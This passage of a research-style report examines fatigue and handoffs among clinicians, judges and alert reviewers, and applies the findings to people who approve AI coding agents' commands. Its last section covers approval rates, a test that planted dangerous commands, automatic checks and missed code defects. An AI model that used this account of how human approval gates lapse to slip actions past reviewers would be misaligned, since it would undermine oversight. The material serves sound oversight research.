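|---|---|---|
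| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Injuries from errors | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors in taking a history or examining the patient | 0.8 | 0 |
| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Errors with several causes or of other kinds | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Injuries from treatment without an error | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and injuries from errors by 30%. The handoffs improved on all 14 items that the researchers scored. They took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4, and residents spent no less time with patients. A typical evening session covered about 11 patients, so it lasted a little under half an hour.

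No hospital in the study continued without I-PASS for comparison, so anything else that changed over the year between the two periods could have reduced errors. For example, the first hospitals began collecting data in January 2011, and the 16-hour limit on American interns' shifts took effect that July, so the American hospitals in this group adopted I-PASS and the new limit together.

The hospitals started in three waves, so the researchers could have partly solved this problem by comparing hospitals that had switched with those still using their old handoffs. But their statistical model compared each hospital before and after the switch and had no term for calendar time, so it could not separate the programme's effect from a general trend.

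Starmer and colleagues argue that a general trend would also have reduced injuries that did not involve an error, and these hardly changed. But there were only about 165 such injuries before and 146 after, and a 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 25% to a rise of about 17%. These data therefore do not rule out a general improvement as large as the 23% fall in errors.

The nurses who searched for errors knew whether I-PASS was in use. The doctors who classified incidents did not, but they saw only what the nurses found. Errors in taking a history or examining a patient fell from 43 across the nine hospitals to none, which suggests that the searching or recording changed. A handoff programme could plausibly reduce these errors, but it is unlikely to have eliminated them in more than 5,000 admissions.

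Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, but at one of the other three they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions. Handoffs improved at all nine, so better handoffs did not reliably bring fewer errors. Two hospitals with very high initial error rates account for much of the overall fall. Without them, errors fell by 13%. However, the result doesn't depend on how the hospitals are weighted, since errors fell by an average of 25% (95% interval 9% to 39%) when each counts equally. The hospitals' results were much more consistent than those from the six ROSTERS units.

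I-PASS probably reduced errors, though perhaps by less than 23%. The study can't show which part of I-PASS worked, because every hospital introduced the whole package at once. A company that copies only the five headings can't count on the same result, since the residents also had training, practice and someone watching them.

### Later tests of I-PASS

In a 2023 study by Starmer's group, doctors at 32 hospitals reported 47% fewer handoff-related adverse events after the hospitals adopted I-PASS. Like the original study, it compared events before and after adoption, but it relied on doctors' own reports, so its larger effect is weaker evidence than the original result.

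Most other follow-ups have measured handoff quality. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of nine handoff items were still better 18 months after training than before it. Readmissions and several complications did not change significantly, but many things besides handoffs affect these outcomes, just as many things besides interns' errors affect deaths.

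*Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (2026), an audit at a teaching hospital in Sudan, found improvement in every element despite shortages of supplies and poor information systems. Doctors can evidently learn the format in very different hospitals. Experienced doctors may be harder to persuade than trainees, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (2025) treats it as an open question whether they will keep using the format.

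Handoffs can be very poor without such a programme. The 2024 analysis of internal medicine handoffs found that doctors left out almost half of the essential information, and that receivers rarely summarized what they had heard. Even trained staff drift back to old habits, which *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls the programme's most evident limitation. The paper cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors.

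The 2024 analysis also repeats a common claim that ineffective handoffs cause 80% of serious medical errors. This is hard to reconcile with I-PASS, where injuries from errors fell by 30% as handoffs improved greatly. Some handoffs were surely still bad, but the 80% figure probably includes errors in which communication played some part but which a better handoff would not have prevented.

### A change of anaesthetist

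The effect of handoffs is easier to isolate in surgery than in ward care, because many operations have no handoff. An anaesthetist, who keeps the patient unconscious and stable, may hand over to another when a long operation runs past the end of a shift.

Saager and colleagues (2014), in *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care*, found that each handoff raised the odds of death or a major complication in hospital by 8%. The effect was about the same for senior anaesthetists, trainees and nurse anaesthetists. Jones and colleagues (2018) studied a larger group, 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario. Of the 5,941 patients whose anaesthetist handed over completely and left, 44% died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, compared with 29% of the others. After adjustment, the gap was 6.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 9.1), or one extra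 bad outcome for every 15 handoffs.

Sun and colleagues (2022) found an even larger effect in 102,156 heart operations (*Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults*). At any given time in the first 30 days, patients who had a handoff were 1.89 times as likely to die as similar patients who did not.

The operations with handoffs were different from the start, so the handoffs may not have caused these effects. In Ontario, operations with handoffs lasted 321 minutes on average, compared with 199 for the others, and 42% were urgent, compared with 27%. They were also much more likely to be brain operations. If the handoffs did cause the effects, hospitals ought to avoid changing anaesthetists almost regardless of how tired they are.

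Comparing operations with and without a handoff can make handoffs look harmful when they are not. Suppose a hospital performs 9,000 routine operations and 1,000 difficult ones. Complications follow 25% of the routine operations and 60% of the difficult ones, whether or not the anaesthetist changes. Difficult operations take longer, so 10% of them have a handoff, compared with 2% of routine ones. Complications then follow 37.5% of the 280 operations with a handoff and 28.2% of the 9,720 without one. The rate is about nine percentage points higher with a handoff only because a larger share of those operations are difficult.

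Jones and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses and for the operation's type, urgency and length, which cut the gap from 14.1 points to 6.8. They could not adjust for what happened during the operation. If a patient bleeds heavily, a three-hour operation may take six hours and run past the end of the anaesthetist's shift. The bleeding then causes both the handoff and the later complications. Adjusting for length doesn't fix this, because it compares that patient with someone whose six-hour operation went as planned.

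Only random assignment deals with the problem. In the HandiCAP trial (Meersch and colleagues, 2022), 12 German hospitals randomly assigned 1,817 patients to have either a complete handoff during surgery or none. ESAIC, the European society for anaesthesia and intensive care, described it as the first randomized trial of the question. All the patients were due to have major operations of at least two hours, and nearly all had a serious illness besides the one that required surgery.

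Within 30 days, 30% of patients in the handoff group and 33% in the other group had died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication. The estimated difference was 2.5 percentage points in favour of handoffs, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.8 points in favour to 1.9 points against. Nineteen patients died in the handoff group and 30 in the other, a difference that could also be due to chance.

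The trial was much smaller than the Ontario study, but it was large enough to contradict it. The upper end of the trial's interval, 1.9 extra bad outcomes per 100 patients, is less than half the lower end of the Ontario study's interval. The trial can't rule out the 8% increase in odds that Saager and colleagues estimated, because its interval includes increases of up to 10%.

Some of the disagreement could also come from the handoffs themselves. Anaesthetists in a trial know their handoffs are being studied, and may take more care than at the end of an ordinary shift. None of the hospitals used a standard protocol, however, so special training does not explain the result. The first handoff typically came after about two hours and 24 minutes, when the outgoing anaesthetist was unlikely to be exhausted by that operation. HandiCAP therefore tested the harm from changing anaesthetists more than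 the benefit of replacing a tired one.

Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, pooled HandiCAP with 13 retrospective studies and concluded that handoffs raise the risk of death and complications by 44%. Pooling cannot remove a bias that most of the studies share, and it obscures the result of HandiCAP, the only trial designed to avoid that bias. HandiCAP is therefore better evidence than the pooled estimate. The 44% figure is also well above the adjusted results of the three largest studies, which range from a 2% decrease to a 23% increase. The pooling method gives small studies almost as much weight as large ones when results vary this widely.

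### What a newcomer notices

A handoff can also help the patient, because the person taking over has to look at everything for the first time. Someone who has settled on an explanation tends to fit new facts into it, and someone who has watched a number drift for three hours may no longer notice that it is abnormal.

Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer who studied accidents in anaesthesia, found in 1982 that, among reported incidents, a change of anaesthetist had revealed a problem more often than it had caused one. His group collected reports of critical incidents, meaning mistakes or equipment failures that harmed a patient or could have done so, and picked out those that involved one anaesthetist relieving another. Some relief anaesthetists had given the wrong drug or dose because of a poor handoff, but others had discovered a problem that the first anaesthetist had missed.

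Incident reports can't show how often anaesthetists discover problems or lose information at handoffs. A discovery is memorable and easy to attribute to the newcomer, but if a lost fact causes trouble four hours later, nobody may connect it with the handoff. The reports also omit every problem that both anaesthetists missed.

A study by Terekhov and colleagues of 140,754 operations, which Zou and colleagues included in their pooled analysis, looked at complete handoffs and at short breaks, in which a colleague takes over until the first anaesthetist returns. Operations with breaks had 7% lower odds of death or a major complication (95% confidence interval 2% to 11%), while complete handoffs made no clear difference. A benefit from breaks is plausible, because the anaesthetist rests and a colleague sees the case afresh, but the person who knows the case comes back. However, anaesthetists are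 unlikely to take a break when a patient is unstable. This would make breaks look safer than they are, just as long and difficult operations make handoffs look more dangerous.

The fresh-eyes effect raises a difficulty for programmes like I-PASS. An outgoing doctor who has misunderstood a case will pass on the misunderstanding, and a clear, confident summary may make the newcomer less likely to question it. Cooper and Kamdar ask whether the usual order should be reversed, with the newcomer reviewing the case before asking questions. The I-PASS study did not test the effect of order. Cooper and Kamdar also recommend that the newcomer check the patient's condition directly. Looking first lets the newcomer form her own view before hearing someone else's, but the handoff takes longer and she may not know where to look.

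### Risks that better handoffs can and cannot remove

HandiCAP suggests that a change of person does little harm in itself when conditions are good. In an operating theatre, the two anaesthetists talk face to face about one patient, who is in front of them and connected to monitors, whereas a night doctor on a ward may take over a dozen patients in half an hour without seeing any of them. The I-PASS results suggest that a good part of the risk on wards comes from poor handoffs, with missing task lists, vague summaries and no check on what the receiver has understood.

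A newsletter post, *Checklist for intraoperative handoffs*, discusses similar evidence from surgery. At one hospital, the extra risk associated with handoffs fell modestly after anaesthetists adopted a structured format, and stayed lower for two years. The researchers cautioned that the timing did not prove the format caused the drop. If sicker patients explain most of the apparent risk, a change in which operations had handoffs could produce the same drop.

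Even a well-run handoff covers only what the outgoing person knows to be important. The reviewer in the opening example can warn her colleague about the billing table if the request to delete it is already in the queue, but if the agent makes that request two hours after she leaves, she would have had to foresee it. A contingency plan helps with dangers someone has thought of. For other dangers, the newcomer needs to already know the history or have a reason to search for it, whereas the original reviewer knew it from being there.

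Starmer and colleagues suggest that hospitals could reduce errors from both fatigue and handoffs by combining shorter shifts with better handoffs. The Boston trial's overlapping shifts and sign-out template were an attempt at this, but none of the four trials of doctors' schedules randomly assigned units to a full handoff programme. More frequent handoffs would still take more time. At 2.5 minutes per patient, handing over 11 patients occupies two doctors for about 28 minutes a day if done once and about 83 minutes if done three times. Neither doctor can give full attention to anything else during a handoff.

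## Studies of people who read cases or clear alerts all day

A reviewer's work is more like that of radiologists, nurses who answer medical advice lines or doctors who click through electronic reminders than like ward medicine. Software records when these clinicians make each decision, so researchers can follow them through real working days.

### A million mammograms

In England, two people independently read every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), in batches of about 35 women. If attention fades over a batch and both readers follow the same order, they will both be least attentive for the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested a simple remedy, having one reader read the batch in reverse order.

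The trial ran for a year at 46 screening centres, with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Software randomly assigned about 37,700 batches to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which excludes the improvement the researchers had hoped for, one extra cancer per 2,000 women. Readers called back 4.14% of women for further tests when they used opposite orders and 4.17% when they used the same order.

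The remedy failed because cancer detection declined little, if at all, over a batch. A reader was about as likely to find a cancer in the fortieth woman as in the first (odds ratio 0.99, interval 0.93 to 1.05). But readers became less suspicious as they went on. On average, a single reader wanted to recall 6.4% of the women in first position and 4.6% of those in fortieth.

In a follow-up, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the same data to study longer sessions. Many readers had gone straight from one batch to the next, so the researchers could study runs of up to 200 women without a 20-minute break. Most readers took more than two hours to read 200. By the end, the recall rate had fallen from 4.7% to 3.2%, and the average time per woman from 74 seconds to 55. Cancer detection did not fall significantly.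 The researchers concluded that accuracy improves with time on task and that readers should be free to work long sessions.

Because some readers went through a batch backwards, the women who came last for one reader came first for another. Recall fell as readers worked through the batch in either order, so the cause was their time on task and not the kind of women at the end of the list.

The conclusion about missed cancers is less certain. The odds ratio for finding a cancer was 0.998 for every five additional women, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, that compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. The English data therefore don't rule out a decline over a long session as large as the one in Mackworth's clock test, where watchers detected about 14% fewer signals in their last half hour than in their first.

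Signal detection theory also predicts a small fall. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that readers' sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same while their decision threshold rose, as in the earlier example of the habituated reviewer. Suppose a reader starts a session by finding 80% of cancers and wrongly recalling 4.0% of healthy women. If she raises her threshold until she wrongly recalls only 2.6%, the same simple model implies that she will find about 74% of cancers, which is also a fall of roughly 8%.

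*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), a Norwegian study of 2.9 million readings, did find a decline. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, over the first 100 women of a session, the number of cancers Norwegian readers found fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women (5%), and their false recalls fell by 10 per 1,000 (19%). The English study estimated a fall in detection of about 4% over 100 women, so the two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian readers avoided about 50 false recalls for each additional cancer they missed. That trade-off might be acceptable to a screening service but not to a company whose agents can delete billing records.

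Even a fall of 8% over two hours is modest compared with what laboratory studies led people to expect, and regulators have relied on those studies. European rules limit airport baggage screeners to 20 or 30 minutes of continuous viewing. In one field study, screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks detected as many simulated weapons as those on the 20-minute limit. Their detection declined over time only when bags came quickly.

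One likely reason that experts hold up better than Mackworth's watchers is that they can work at their own pace. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has decided, whereas a double step on a clock face is gone in a second. Requests at an approval gate also wait, so a reviewer who sets her own pace resembles the mammogram reader. If forty agents are stalled until she responds, she is under pressure to hurry, more like the screener with too many bags.

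Harder images may tire people sooner. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI* found that readers' overall accuracy tended to worsen once a batch exceeded 50 MRI scans, each of which contains more images than a mammogram. A long chain of an agent's commands is probably more like an MRI scan than a mammogram.

Breast screening readers also get a lot of support. They must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and sit an annual test, and their centres hold monthly reviews of cancers that appeared between screenings. They also know that a colleague will read the same images. Few reviewers of agents are likely to have all of this. The trial did not record how long anyone had slept or worked, so it provides good evidence about time on task but none about night work.

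### Radiologists at night

*Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020) covers four years of abdominal and pelvic CT scans that 32 fellows read alone outside normal hours at one American hospital. Fellows are doctors who have finished their radiology residency and are training in a narrower field. Senior radiologists later checked every scan. The fellows made errors that affected a patient's care in 2.0% of 2,195 daytime scans and 3.0% of 7,895 night-time scans.

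Most of the excess errors came in the second half of a night assignment, when the error rate was 3.7%. The rate in the first half was 2.5%, and chance could easily explain the difference between that and the daytime rate.

Volume is an unlikely cause of the errors in this study, because the fellows worked less intensely at night, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists make significantly more mistakes on the night shift*. Each fellow also had at least 11 hours off before an assignment, according to the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions, so very short breaks between shifts are not the cause either. But the second half of the night combines more hours of reading, more hours awake and the body's night-time low. Separating their effects would require shifts that start at different times, such as 6 p.m. and midnight.

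A much larger study found a smaller difference. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, used 5.9 million scans that a teleradiology company, whose radiologists read scans remotely, had interpreted for American hospitals. Hospital staff later issued their own final reports. For common scans, major disagreements with the final report occurred in 0.13% of cases by day and 0.14% overnight. For advanced scans they rose from 0.15% to 0.23%, or eight more per 10,000. (The paper also gives a relative risk of 0.57 for common scans read by day compared with overnight. The rates themselves imply 0.93, so either a very large adjustment or a mistake lies behind that figure.)

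The two studies' error rates differ about twentyfold, which must be partly because they looked for errors differently. The fellows' seniors set out to review every scan, whereas the teleradiology figures depend on a hospital radiologist noticing and recording a disagreement during ordinary work. A company that learns of its reviewers' misses only when something breaks will likewise count a small fraction of them.

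Zhou's result for advanced scans makes sense if tired people can still do familiar work but have less capacity for hard cases. The laboratory evidence partly conflicts with this explanation, since a night without sleep impaired reasoning less than it impaired attention. Advanced scans may also be more urgent or more complicated at 3 a.m. than at 3 p.m., and the study could not assign them to hours at random.

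Other results are mixed. The review *Errors in Radiology* cites a study of residents on 12-hour overnight shifts in which 29% of major errors fell in the last two hours, compared with the 17% expected if errors were spread evenly. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* reports that seniors corrected emergency reports slightly less often at night than by day. The junior doctors at that hospital read about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, and had 24 hours of rest before each night shift. The lighter workload, the extra rest, or both may have protected them.

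*Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* found no difference in accuracy between the hours of the night across 993 scans. But only 56 had a significant error, or a handful for each hour, so the study could easily have missed a pattern like the fellows'. On balance, radiologists probably make more errors late at night, roughly 50% more in the study that searched hardest for errors.

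### How many scans in a shift

The amount of work people do on night shifts and long shifts often differs from that on other shifts, and two studies have tried to measure the effect of volume itself. The more widely cited one, *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, examined 4,294 major errors in 2.9 million scans at a teleradiology practice. Errors peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours of a shift. Shifts with an error averaged 119 scans, compared with 68 for all shifts, and the study concluded that higher volumes are associated with more errors.

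That comparison does not show that busy radiologists are less accurate, because the exposure effect applies to scans as it does to hours. If every scan carries the same small risk, the average volume of shifts with an error is approximately

mean + (standard deviation)² ÷ mean

where both figures describe all shifts. The standard deviation was 60.2, so the formula gives 67.6 + 60.2² ÷ 67.6, or about 121 scans. The observed 119 is almost exactly what a constant error rate would produce.

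The peak after ten hours has a similar weakness. It appears to be a peak in the number of errors, not in errors per scan, so it depends partly on how many scans radiologists read each hour. For anyone who starts in the evening, later hours of the shift are also later hours of the night. The finding is a reason for caution about shifts longer than ten hours, but it doesn't establish ten hours as the right limit.

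Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, compared error rates on quieter and busier shifts at one American academic hospital. Specialists in brain and spine imaging made 1.34 recorded errors per 1,000 scans on shifts of 19 scans or fewer, 1.88 on shifts of 20 to 28, and 2.60 on busier ones. None of the shifts ran overnight, so the night-time dip in alertness can't explain the rise.

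The paper recommends a limit of 19 to 26 scans, but the evidence for that range is weak. The researchers tried many cut-off points and kept those that separated the groups most clearly, which tends to exaggerate the differences. They also did not account for shift length, and a nine-hour shift allows more scans than a six-hour one. A radiologist who read 40 scans may have made more errors because she hurried, worked longer or had already read so many, and each of these causes has a different remedy.

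The paper also makes arithmetic errors that overstate the benefit of reading fewer scans per shift. It describes the error rate at 67 to 90 scans as 226% higher than at 19 or fewer, but the rate is 126% higher (2.26 times as high). Bringing every shift down to the lowest rate would cut errors by 43%, not the 57% that the paper gives. The difference between the quietest and busiest shifts is still large, and it is in the same direction as the workload results from ROSTERS.

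### Judges before lunch

Many people believe in what psychologists call decision fatigue, the idea that making decisions is tiring and that decisions get worse as they accumulate. The best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), a study of Israeli parole hearings by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. Two meal breaks divided the judges' day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The sample was more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges over 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *how extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011).

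The researchers think tired judges tend to choose the easy answer, which is to keep the prisoner in prison. At an approval gate, the easy answer is to approve.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected the same year that the order of cases was not random. After talking to lawyers and officials, they reported that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. This order would make refusals more common towards the end of a session even if the board never tired. But on these figures, the success rate would fall only to around 15%, not near zero, even if every prisoner at the end of a session lacked a lawyer. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they took legal representation into account.

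Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed by simulation that sensible time management could produce much of the rest of the effect. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals. If a judge has a rough idea of how long the next case will take, and goes to lunch early when it looks too long to finish, the cases heard just before lunch will mostly be quick ones, and so mostly refusals. Sessions with many cases also have many short cases, so the highest-numbered positions in the order would contain few favourable rulings anyway.

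The study cannot separate the effects of hunger, time on task and the number of decisions from the effects of how the board arranged its day, and it did not measure whether any decision was right. Fatigue may still have affected the judges, but the famous drop to zero should carry very little weight in planning shifts.

### Nurses at the end of a shift

*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites studies that found similar patterns among doctors, who prescribed more antibiotics as a shift went on and more opioids for back pain towards the end of the day. But patients who come at 5 p.m. may differ from those who come at 9 a.m., and appointment records alone cannot show whether the doctors or the patients changed.

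*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) compares nurses early and late in their shifts who take similar calls at the same time. The nurses work on Sweden's medical advice line, where they rate how urgently each caller needs care on a five-level scale. Morning and afternoon shifts overlap for a few hours, and incoming calls go to whoever is free. During the overlap, the morning nurses have worked for an average of 6.5 hours and the afternoon nurses for about half an hour.

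The researchers fixed their hypotheses and methods before they saw the data, which few earlier studies of decision fatigue had done. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings to be safe, and would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint. People have a worry similar to the second prediction about approval gates, where a reviewer's usual answer is yes and tired reviewers may give it more often.

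In 9,648 calls from the overlap period, the nurses near the end of their shift rated urgency 0.07 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4 (interval roughly 0 to 0.14). Their odds of choosing their usual rating were 7% higher (interval 6% lower to 20% higher). In a second comparison, of intense runs of calls before and after a break, both differences were small and opposite to the prediction.

The paper reports that the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, depends on how large an effect the researchers thought possible beforehand. Their model allowed for effects of around 10 points on a scale only four points long, and so wide a range makes a small effect look unlikely. An approximate recalculation for urgency in the overlap period, using effects of around 0.28 points, the size the study was designed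 to detect, gives a ratio of about 1.4 in favour of fatigue, which is no real evidence either way. The intervals are a better guide, and they exclude a large effect of a day's work on these ratings but not a small one.

The study also shows why time of day may be a poor proxy for fatigue. Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of callers at about 8 a.m., 19.3% at 6 p.m. and 21.1% at midnight. A researcher using that proxy could have reported the rise as strong evidence of decision fatigue, but Andersson and colleagues think it more likely reflects which people call at night and when ordinary clinics are open.

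Of the available studies, this one best separates the effect of accumulated work from that of time of day, but it covers only daytime shifts of six to eight hours with regular breaks. The nurses also had software that guided them through symptoms. The study measured the ratings nurses gave but not whether they were correct, so a tired nurse who rated some callers too high and others too low could have the same average as a rested one.

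### Reminders that doctors dismiss

Electronic records interrupt doctors with warnings about drugs and reminders about tests or vaccines. Doctors dismiss between 49% and 96% of these alerts, and the usual explanation is "alert fatigue." Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, pointed out that the term covers two ideas. Doctors might have too much to sort through at once (overload), or they might gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times (habituation). Fewer alerts would help with overload, while changing how an alert looks might help with habituation.

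The study covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of community health centres in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug warnings a year. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders but fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

Clinicians with heavier workloads, measured by visits a year, accepted about the same share of reminders as other clinicians. But acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. A reminder counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats.

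The 30% figure could arise even if clinicians kept paying attention. They received about 3.2 reminders per visit. If a clinician has time to act on only a fixed number per visit, an increase from 2.2 reminders to 3.2 lowers her acceptance rate by 31%, even if she reads every one. Repeated dismissals could also occur without inattention, because a clinician who had a good reason to dismiss a reminder in March will probably have the same reason in June. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88% of its later appearances, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it.

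The workload finding is also weaker than it sounds, because visits per year mostly measure whether a doctor works full time. A part-time doctor may still have had rushed mornings, and the study did not measure time pressure.

Ancker and colleagues tested for habituation by following six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients seen later in the season had already had the vaccine. Six reminders is a small sample, and the paper cites another study in which doctors' responses to a new alert about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The clinicians in Ancker's study had also seen thousands of alerts before the new ones arrived. If they had already learned to dismiss alerts of that kind, acceptance of a new reminder would start low and stay low. The result is therefore evidence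 against the idea that each reminder loses its effect separately, but it is little evidence on whether clinicians had a general habit of dismissing alerts.

So the study can distinguish repetition from the yearly number of visits, but it can't show whether people dismissed alerts through inattention or sound judgement, because nobody checked which dismissals were mistakes. It also did not measure sleep. Its most useful result for approval gates is that repeats are common and people rarely change their answer to them. A system that stored a reviewer's earlier decision could leave out many such requests, provided that nothing relevant had changed since, as something had at ten o'clock in the opening example.

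Relevance and timing also affect how people respond to alerts. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart to do something else. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, describes some staff ignoring alarms or switching them off when most were false. It found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors.

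Analysts in security operations centres, who watch an organisation's computer networks day and night, probably have the job most like a reviewer's. Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). The analysts described an overwhelming number of alarms that came to nothing. In many cases the software had correctly spotted something unusual, such as a large file transfer at night, but an analyst who knew the organisation could see an innocent reason for it. Clearing these alarms takes local knowledge that is easily lost at a handoff.

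Interviews can't show how many real attacks analysts miss, or whether they miss more at the end of a night shift. Airports already insert images of simulated weapons among real bags to see whether screeners catch them. A security centre that planted test alarms at random hours could compare misses by time of night, time on shift and length of queue. Almost none of the studies of radiologists, judges or doctors could make that comparison.

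## Field data and simulations of people approving agent actions

Companies that sell coding agents can record every request a user approves or rejects. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some of this data, and Anthropic also mixed dangerous commands with harmless ones to see how many people would stop the dangerous ones. Other researchers have planted errors in an agent's code, followed reviewers over several months, or simulated a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate.

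### What a high approval rate can show

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was built to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex.

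Even careful reviewers would approve nearly everything if nearly every request were sound. If 3 requests in 100 are harmful, a reviewer who catches all of them and raises no false alarms approves 97%, the same as one who rejects 3% at random without reading. An automatic reviewer at OpenAI examines every request it receives and still approves about 99%.

Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual requests, so they evidently do object to some things. But a plan has many more parts to disagree with, and a user may reject one just because she wants the work done differently. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users who tire of the prompts can switch them off, so the people still answering them in August may differ from those who answered earlier in the year.

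### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic tested whether people read permission requests by having 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured.

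Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding their decisions to auto mode's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Not reading is a simpler explanation for the testers' low catch rate than reading every request but objecting only on very strong evidence. If the fresh reviewer in the earlier signal detection example read one request in seven and approved the rest unread, she would catch about 13% of the harmful ones. For the habituated reviewer in that example to read every request and catch only 13.6% of the harmful ones, she would need a threshold so high that she held up about one harmless request in 50,000. Real Claude Code users reject about 3% of requests, though sometimes for reasons other than danger.

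The testers also had little reason to care. The code was not theirs, nothing they valued was at risk, and they may have wanted to finish quickly. An engineer protecting her own company's billing records would probably do better. Anthropic was testing a product it wanted to promote, and it does not report how often the testers rejected harmless requests. The result is good evidence that people can approve obviously dangerous commands in large numbers, but 13.6% is a poor estimate for a trained reviewer.

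Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring approval fatigue directly. Lack of sleep is unlikely to explain such a steep fall within one session. But Anthropic does not say how many testers are behind either figure or whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. Testers who click quickly may also reach 50 requests more often, so the later group could contain more careless people.

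The fall is much steeper than among English mammogram readers, whose cancer detection fell by an estimated 8% as they read 200 women's mammograms. Those readers had trained for years and knew that a missed cancer could kill someone. How quickly people stop paying attention therefore depends on more than the number of decisions they make.

### Code that looked fine

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had to do more than approve a command. Thirty-six people, most with intermediate programming skills, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks and failed the supplied checks on two. On the other two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

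Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers to flag which of their approvals may be wrong.

Unlike many of Anthropic's testers, these people usually checked the agent's work. They went beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 cases, but often checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total charges, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

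In 23 cases, participants made only general checks of this kind. In 35, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs, so this does not show that participants who missed the defect would have caught it with five more minutes.

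The catch rate rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second. Between the halves, participants saw how well their earlier solutions had performed. They checked about as often afterwards, but their checks were better targeted. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, since everyone had done three tasks by then.

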